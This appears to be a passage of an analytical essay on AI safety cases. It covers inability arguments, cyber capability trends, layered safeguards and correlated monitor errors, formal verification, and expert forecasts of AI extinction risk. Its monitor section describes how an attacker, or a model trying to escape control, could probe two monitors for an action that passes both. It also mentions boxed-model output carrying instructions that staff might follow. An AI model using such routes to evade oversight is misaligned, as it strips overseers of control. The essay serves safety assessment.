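### Harms nobody listed

To argue that a system can't cause extinction, a developer needs a list of the ways it might do so. Testing every item on the list provides no evidence about ways the list omits. Goemans and colleagues suggest that dealing with uncertainty about these omissions may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

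Developers have made few commitments to look for such routes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may be doing more.

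The template deals with unlisted conventional attacks by testing the easiest attacks first. If a model can't help a beginner with simple attacks, it probably can't help with an unlisted attack that needs greater skill. The same reasoning could work for extinction if all the routes to it needed broadly the same abilities and some were reliably easier than others. But designing a pathogen, taking over infrastructure and manipulating a government require different skills, so a model could be poor at two of these and excellent at the third.

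### What users can add after release

After a developer tests a model, users can attach new tools to it or train it further. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict both. Once a company publishes a model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone can download and modify them, and the company can't take the model offline. Users can also remove its safeguards, so developers of open-weight models need an inability argument more than other developers do.

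One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning, so someone with the missing data might be able to restore the ability. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar concern about governments, which may have private collections of software vulnerabilities that are better training material than anything the testers have.

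They suggest setting the worrying score low enough to leave room for later improvements. This is sensible, but a developer has to know how much room to leave. For 99.99% confidence, the allowance would have to cover nearly every improvement anyone might add while the model was in use.

### How long does inability last?

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the industrial simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10.

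AISI also measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take people. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a developer whose best model could handle only tasks a tenth as long as the dangerous ones would lose that margin in about 16 months. A hundredfold margin would last about 31 months. AISI cautions that the trend isn't a forecast, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid progress in other fields too, with improvement in every area tested.

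An argument that one fixed model is unable to cause catastrophe can still hold after a better model is released, because the new model doesn't make the old one more dangerous. But the developer can't reuse the argument for the new model, and open-weight developers soon face the same problem. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

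OpenAI's own classifications changed almost as quickly. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first release with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August it said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it assigned Astra that level, according to *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios.

Anthropic still makes a limited claim of inability for biological and chemical weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judges that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons of these kinds. The card also says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The judgement therefore depends on Anthropic's view of how much help would be enough to cross the threshold. It could be wrong if Anthropic has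 misjudged that amount or how much help the model gives.

### Where the margin is wide enough

An inability argument can justify extreme confidence for some systems. Suppose a program can only output chess moves. An assessor can accept that it won't cause extinction without 30,000 years of testing, because even the best possible chess move wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or take over a network. The confidence comes from the limits on the program's output, which the assessor can check directly.

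Weak general-purpose models may qualify too. Suppose an old language model can manage only tasks that take a person a minute, while the easiest dangerous task takes a person 1,000 minutes. Suppose also that years of effort by users with better tools and fine-tuning have never increased the length of task a similar model can manage by more than a factor of ten. Even after a tenfold improvement, the model would fall short by a factor of 100. The inability argument would be wrong only if the testers had made a very large error, or several smaller ones in the same direction. An assessor might reasonably consider that less likely than 1 in 10,000, particularly if people had already used the model widely for years.

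This argument fails for a narrow system whose outputs are themselves dangerous. A protein-design model can't hold a conversation or break into a computer, but it might still help someone design a toxin. The argument also fails for a general-purpose model that can do substantial parts of the dangerous work, because a skilled person, a better tool or another AI system may be able to do the rest, and the developer's tests don't measure those.

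Present frontier models don't have such a margin in cybersecurity, where they complete whole attacks on simulated networks, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 suggests that the most capable ones don't have it in biology either. Causing human extinction is far harder than breaking into a company network, and it may well be beyond any present model. But no test measures how much ability extinction would require, so nobody can say how far short today's models fall. To conclude that they couldn't cause it, we have to judge the steps between a measured ability and extinction, and the published evidence doesn't justify 99.99% confidence in that judgement.

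In 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought inability arguments might be adequate for the frontier models of the time, but expected more capable models to need arguments based on safeguards or on the system's trustworthiness. Developers had reached that point in cybersecurity by September 2026, when OpenAI released a model at its "Critical" level and relied on restricted access and refusals to keep most users from using its most dangerous abilities.

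## Can layered safeguards or mathematical proof supply what testing cannot?

A developer that can't argue its system is unable to cause a catastrophe has to rely on safeguards, usually more than one. Suppose an AI system attempts something once a year that would cause extinction if nothing stopped it. A second model reads each action before it takes effect, and a filter blocks dangerous network traffic. Each safeguard misses one attempt in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss one attempt in 10,000, which puts the yearly risk exactly at the threshold.

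Multiplying failure rates also greatly reduces the number of trials needed. About 300 trials without a miss give 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a hundred times. Testing two safeguards separately would therefore take 600 trials, while testing them together for one failure in 10,000 would take 30,000. Adding a third independent safeguard would lower the risk to one in a million and require only 300 more trials.

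The sums change if the safeguards sometimes fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, both might trust a log that the AI system can alter. Suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats the other as well. Shared failures then let through 5 attempts in 10,000, which is 5% of one in a hundred. The remaining failures coincide by chance in about 0.9 attempts in 10,000, so the pair fails about six times in 10,000. A third safeguard with the same weakness would prevent nearly all the chance coincidences but none of the shared failures:

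| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards fail together | Three safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 |

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Some software engineers hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, the versions run side by side and the system follows the majority. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives the naive calculation, in which three versions that each fail once in 1,000 would together fail once in a billion.

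Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

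Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. In the most striking case, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup to version 8, even though the two came from different universities.

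Some of the shared mistakes came from ordinary gaps in knowledge. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said it measured a casual classroom process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

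In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence. A later experiment led by NASA tested for it with 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics favoured. One of the critics took part, and the programs again failed together more often than independence would predict. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to blame on careless students.

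Extra versions can still improve reliability. When Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 70 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than six hundredfold. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that Airbus flight controls have built up a huge record of use with apparently no critical failure where the design included separate versions. But such a record takes years of flying to build, and an assessor can't tell from it how much the extra version contributed.

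### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that each program independently has a 50% chance of failing on each of the other 1%. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs overall. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 1 in 400 of all inputs, which is 100 times the rate of 1 in 40,000 obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates.

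Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the variance, so it underestimates the chance that both fail unless all inputs are equally hard.

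Butler and Finelli show why a developer can't measure the dependence between programs and allow for it when failures are very rare. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A hundred-year test would still have about a 91% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

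Experiments can therefore show that failures aren't independent when joint failures are common, as they were in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but they can't confirm independence when joint failures need to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli considered using a general formula to predict joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure, but concluded that validating the formula would take even more testing than validating a single system.

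The AI example at the start is less extreme, since a developer could run 30,000 simulated attempts against both safeguards at once. That test would reveal a common cause of failure that appears in the simulation, but not one that appears only in real use, such as an attack that looks harmless to both the model and the filter.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known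 connection, did so more than 99.8% of the time.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Accuracy was still linked to shared errors after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, design and size, which suggests that the best available monitors may also be the least independent. When the researchers used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

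Later studies also found that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are of similar size, averaging their forecasts improves accuracy only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given.

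Choosing models that differ more might help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. If two models' texts share many patterns, a compression program can store them together in little more space than it needs for one. The researchers removed the part of this measure that came from how often each character appeared, then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, beyond what chance would produce. This excess was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar, but still well above zero. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether combining the most different models makes a system more reliable.

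All these studies used exam questions or forecasts, and detecting a dangerous action is a different task. Two monitors could make more independent errors on that task, particularly if one checks the model's reasoning and the other checks only its network traffic. But the errors in these studies were accidental. An attacker who can probe both monitors will look for an action that gets past both, and so might a model that is trying to escape control. Both monitors would then miss a much larger share of real attempts than of randomly sampled test cases.

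### The reactor at Sizewell

The British nuclear industry had to combine two imperfect safeguards in the emergency shutdown system at the Sizewell B power station. Either one could shut down the reactor. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the whole system needed a failure probability of no more than one in 10 million demands. The primary safeguard was a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code, and Littlewood and Rushby say that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. Regulators accepted a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands for this computer system.

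To reach the target, the secondary system could therefore fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the demands that the primary computer system failed to handle. The secondary system was much simpler and used fixed wiring, so no software fault could disable both.

Engineers could test the modest claim for the computer, but the claim for the secondary system had to rest on its simplicity and its difference from the computer. It would have taken 10 million demands to produce enough computer failures to show how well the secondary system's wiring coped with them. The arrangement also had the advantage of a known safe state, because either part could stop the reactor.

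The protection system for a newer reactor design proposed for Britain needed a failure probability of one in a billion per demand, a hundred times lower than Sizewell B's. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that engineers' ability to confirm such figures hadn't kept up with the stricter targets.

### A safeguard that may be perfect

Littlewood helped assess Sizewell B, and the difficulty of combining its two parts led to a different kind of argument. He and Rushby consider a complex safeguard, A, which is expected to fail occasionally, and a very simple one, B, which might have no faults. They call B perfect if it would never fail in the relevant way however long it ran. If p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B is the probability that B is not perfect, then the chance that both fail on a demand is at most p_A × p_B.

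It is valid to multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B contains a fault, but not by B's failure rate. If A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. But a hard demand doesn't make B more likely to contain a fault, because any fault was introduced when engineers built it. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that if B has any fault, it fails every time A does. This gives an upper limit on the rate at which both fail, without anyone having to measure how often they fail together.

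This argument could apply to the earlier example of an AI system that screens ten malicious DNA orders a year, where every wrong approval counts as an extinction. Suppose the AI model wrongly approves one malicious order in 1,000, so it has about a 1% chance of approving at least one in a year. A simple program also compares every order with a list of dangerous sequences, and an assessor judges that the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The yearly risk is then at most 1% × 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the threshold. Testing the AI model to support its assumed error rate would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 300,000 if the model had to meet the threshold alone.

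The argument works only if B is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, which excludes any large neural network. The two safeguards must also share very little machinery, because a flaw in the shared part can defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by a poor method of cleaning up sensor readings, a step for which the aircraft had no separate backup.

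To count as perfect, B must also prevent the catastrophe, not merely follow its instructions. If the list omits a dangerous sequence, the screening program is imperfect even if its code has no bugs.

The hardest condition concerns the assessor's knowledge. She doesn't know p_A or p_B exactly, and one mistake could make both of her estimates too low. For instance, if biologists have failed to recognise a sequence as dangerous, it may be missing from both the list and the tests of the AI model. Littlewood and Rushby's method allows for this by including a probability, C, that a common factor defeats both safeguards. The total risk is then about C + p_A × p_B. In the DNA example, C would have to be below about 9 in 100,000 to keep the yearly risk within the threshold, and the 3,000 trials don't show that it is.

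### What a proof can establish

Engineers can use formal verification to support a claim that a simple program is perfect. They write the program and the required property in a mathematical language, and software constructs or checks a proof that the program always has the property. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input, including any rare trigger that no tester had thought of. It would also hold even if the system could recognise a test.

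Rushby lists three ways a proof can still mislead. The first is wrong requirements, which he says seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The second is that engineers may translate the right requirements into mathematics incorrectly, or leave gaps between what they verified and what they run. The third is a bug in the proof software. Rushby worries least about the third, though it tends to be the main concern of people outside the field. The part of the software that checks each step can be very small, and in one widely used tool it is only about 400 lines long. Translation errors are far more common. When researchers used software to check a number of formal specifications written by hand, they found flaws in most of them.

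Rushby suggests that with enough care, an assessor could put the chance of a translation error at about 1 in 10,000, the chance of a harmful gap at about the same, and the chance of a bug in the proof software at 1 in 100,000. Together these come to about 1 in 4,800. If a flawed proof meant a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 in 95,000, well below the threshold of 1 in 10,000.

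But these figures are his judgement of what would be feasible for small, simple software, and he excludes wrong requirements from the calculation because he regards them as a flaw in the whole safety case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor cannot check a figure like 1 in 10,000 against past results.

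### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from small programs to the effects of powerful AI systems. The family of approaches it describes has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

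Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model would contain equations for how pressure responds to each valve, including uncertainty about leaks and faulty sensors. The specification might be that the chance of the pressure exceeding a safe limit must be below one in a million per year. The verifier would either prove that the system's control rules meet the specification, or check each proposed action and block any that it couldn't prove safe. With the second method, nobody would need to understand the AI system's internal workings.

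A mathematical proof would appeal to a regulator because it could guarantee a numerical limit on the risk. That limit would cover every situation in the world model, including those nobody had tested. The regulator could also check the proof without trusting the developer, or even the AI system that wrote it.

The proof applies only to the world model, which may not match the real world. Engineers can write good equations for pressure in a pipe, but nobody has equations for whether a message will persuade an operator to disable a safeguard, or for everything a new molecule might do in a human body. As with any safety case, even a small chance that the world model omits an important route to extinction could put the total risk above the threshold, however strong the proof is.

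One reply is that the world model can be cautious without being accurate. It could cover a wide range of possible worlds, and the verifier would approve an action only if it was safe in all of them. That works if the range includes the real world, but the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the range includes worlds where any sentence might persuade someone to do anything, the verifier would have to stop the AI system from speaking. Another reply is to watch for observations that the world model didn't predict and switch to a simple backup when one appears. This would protect a chemical plant from a slow leak, but the switch might come too late if the first surprise was the catastrophe itself.

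A third reply is to give the AI system a narrower job. The model for a chemical plant needs physics and some engineering, while the model for a general-purpose assistant would need a theory of nearly everything people do. Narrowing the job makes the proof more believable but gives up much of the reason for building a general-purpose system.

Developers of frontier models were not relying on guarantees of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's argument about misalignment, for example, rested on experience, training and testing. Proofs about neural networks have mostly concerned small networks and simple properties, such as whether a slight change to an image can alter the label the network gives it. These proofs fall far short of showing that a frontier model won't cause extinction.

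Proof is more promising for the small programs around a model. A developer could run a model on isolated computers and send all its output through a short program that permits only messages in a fixed format. The developer could then prove that the program never lets anything else through, and multiply the small remaining chance that the program is imperfect by the failure rate of a tested monitor. But the calculation would apply only if the model had no other way to affect the world. Staff might connect another cable, or follow instructions in a permitted message. Ruling that out requires claims about people and buildings, which the proof doesn't cover.

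## Can expert judgement settle whether the limit is met?

Nobody can prove that staff will never follow an instruction hidden in a permitted message, so an assessor has to judge how likely they are to do so. She could use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probabilities from people who know more than she does. It can supply estimates for single steps in a safety case, and researchers have also used it to ask directly how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the typical answers of two well-informed groups fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

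### Combining opinions

In an expert elicitation, the organiser first defines the event precisely, so that everyone answers the same question. Each expert gives a probability alone, before a confident colleague can sway them. The organiser then shows the group how far apart the answers are, the experts discuss their reasons, and each revises their answer privately. Finally, the organiser combines the revised answers into one probability.

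Whether a system passes can depend on how the experts' estimates are combined. Suppose five experts put a system's yearly risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit. It would stay the same even if the most worried expert thought catastrophe was certain. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the five answers and taking the fifth root, is about 1 in 29,000, also below the limit. The ordinary average is about 1 in 450, more than 20 times the limit. If the assessor thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which, her own probability should be the ordinary average.

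The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The questions come from the experts' own field, and only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the true answer nine times in ten. Someone with accurate ranges would capture five or fewer of ten answers only about once in 600 attempts, so an expert who does that badly gets almost no weight. Narrower ranges also earn more weight, since anyone can capture the truth with a huge one. Testing matters because people, including experts, tend to be overconfident. Psychologists have repeatedly found that the truth falls outside such ranges much more often than one time in ten.

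Ten test questions can show that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but they show almost nothing about how well the expert judges a probability of 1 in 10,000. The organiser would also struggle to find relevant test questions for human extinction caused by AI, because an expert who can predict next year's benchmark scores may be bad at judging whether a model would seize power.

Even in medicine, experts struggle to estimate the probabilities of rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking specialists to mark probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a line from 0 to 1. The line gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look attractive. (On a line ten centimetres long, 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of a millimetre from the zero end.) Picturing a hundred patients of a particular type didn't help much, because the disease is rare in the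 Netherlands. The researchers also tried lotteries, but the specialists often found the situations too rare or unethical to imagine.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and the rest superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers wanted the two groups to share knowledge and try to persuade each other. Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their own forecasts and writing out their reasons, and there were prizes for good explanations.

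Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted each other's, and those who best predicted the others' forecasts scored highest. The organisers defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of AI-caused extinction from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The yearly rates in this table come from spreading each increase evenly over the years since the previous date, starting in 2023:

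| Extinction by | AI experts | Yearly rate in that period | Superforecasters | Yearly rate in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 1 in 1,800 | 0.03% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | 0.38% | 1 in 14,000 |

Averaged over the 78 years, the experts' 3% comes to about 4 in 10,000 per year, four times the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 per year, half the limit. But neither group thought the risk was constant. Even the experts' rate was below the limit until 2030, and after that it was roughly four to five times the limit. The rates for separate periods are rough, because the person with the median forecast for 2050 may not have had the median forecast for 2100.

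Each group also included many people on both sides of the limit, which the two medians don't show. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to 0.78% by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more.

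*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that seven people, six of them superforecasters, put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean of all the estimates zero, so the analysis left those answers out as unreasonable.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a later exercise in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say the exercise traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

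### Which group should an assessor believe?

Reciprocal scores favour the lower forecasts. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for the experts and 0.088% for the superforecasters. Averaged over the years to 2100, both are well within the yearly limit. If only these people's forecasts counted, the two groups would agree that the world meets it. But the top fifth of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests this may only show that they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

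The experts may have been an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to readers who quoted the full report when discussing the institute's announcement. The effective altruism movement includes many people worried about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have taken extinction more seriously than those who left.

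Events since 2022 don't clearly favour either side. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while a leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, covering various risks, that had resolved by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute says it still hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction.

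### A forecast for the world

The tournament's participants estimated the risk from all the AI in the world, while the threshold applies to one system. No system can pose more risk than all systems combined, so a trustworthy yearly estimate of 1 in 20,000 for the world would show that every system meets the limit. The experts' figure of 4 in 10,000 doesn't show that any particular system exceeds the limit, because if ten systems shared that risk equally, each would pose a risk of 1 in 25,000, which is below it.

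These forecasts also allow for the chance that powerful AI never arrives, and for precautions people might take if it does. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be AI able to replace human labour cheaply or transform the economy to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Spread over the same 78 years, 1% is about 1 in 7,800 per year, so on that assumption the superforecasters' median also exceeds the limit.

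Some people who build AI give much higher figures. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade are over 10%. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 1% per year, a hundred times the limit. He also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control, so his estimate seems to depend heavily on systems that don't exist yet. It could be right even if Anthropic is also right that one of its present models poses very low risk.

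Newer surveys also have problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* reports on 89 people who attended an event on the subject in March 2026. Their median probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards. They had chosen to attend, and a single event shifted their median by 20 points. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers more widely, but Narayanan and Kapoor note criticism that the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

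The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel on AI progress. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that someone who is sure the share will be 23% and someone who is barely confident of it would both answer 23%. The institute changed its wording.

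### Can anyone be calibrated at one in ten thousand?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this for events she calls 1 in 10,000 takes a lot of forecasts. Suppose we want to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one whose "1 in 10,000" events happen 1 in 1,000 times. If each makes 6,300 independent forecasts, we'd expect 0.63 events for the calibrated forecaster and 6.3 for the overconfident one. If we accept anyone with two events or fewer, we'd wrongly reject the calibrated forecaster about 3% of the time and wrongly accept the overconfident one about 5% of the time.

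This check would take 17 years at one resolved forecast a day. Detecting a twofold error would take about 160,000 forecasts. Showing with 95% confidence that the events she forecasts happen less than once in 10,000 forecasts would take about 30,000 forecasts without a single event, the same number of trials as failure-free testing requires.

An insurer could collect that many forecasts about house fires, but it would rely on records of earlier fires, so its success wouldn't show that anyone can judge such a small probability without records. Waiting to see what happens won't help much either, because humanity's survival to 2100 would raise the odds in favour of the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by less than 3%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledged before the tournament began that slow feedback makes forecasting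 tournaments a poor fit for this subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor are even more pessimistic. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other scores better under a common scoring rule. By their formula, the number of forecasts needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the floor, so a floor of 1 in 10,000 would require about ten million billion.

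Those numbers are so large partly because the score combines all the forecasts, and the rare events hardly affect the total. In the example, events given a 1% chance would happen about one time in 200, and an examiner who looked only at those forecasts would need roughly 3,200 of them to reveal the error. Only one question in a hundred would get a 1% forecast, so the examiner would need about 320,000 questions in all. That is far fewer than a hundred million, but no forecaster on AI extinction has a record anywhere near that long.

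### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The way a survey asks for a probability can change the answer. In a public survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people to give the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%. Others had to complete the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

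People answering in percentages may think first of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while people who have just read about lightning have much smaller numbers in mind. The survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the discussion of the 2023 announcement, one reader proposed separating the two effects by showing very small probabilities to people who answer in percentages, and everyday ones, such as a coin toss, to people who answer "1 in X".

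An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a small effect would matter. The experts' median was only four times the limit and the superforecasters' was half of it, so a fourfold drop in the first or a doubling of the second could have put both groups on the same side of the limit.

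The institute said in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that it wanted to find and validate better ways of eliciting low probabilities. In late 2025, one of its panel report's authors said the institute was testing the effects of question format and would publish more about them.

The format affects readers as well as forecasters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. It advises against comparing risks with different denominators and suggests giving the same risk in more than one format. For instance, a regulator could ask each expert for the expected number of catastrophes in a million years, then show them their answer as a percentage before accepting it.

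### Are these numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that no past events are similar enough to provide the data needed to justify an estimate. Counting deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably suggest a tiny risk, but only from present technology.

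A forecaster could instead rely on a theory. For asteroids, astronomers know how the frequency of impacts changes with size, and they can estimate from physics how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond, so the forecaster has only personal judgement, with no track record to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes an explanation to the people burdened by its policies, and that a forecaster's opinion alone doesn't provide one.

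Critics replied within weeks. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a belief about an event that has never happened. But the two accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular estimates are unreliable and unjustified. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let the public hold forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress. That is a good reason to prefer numbers to words such as "unlikely", but only for questions that someone can eventually check.

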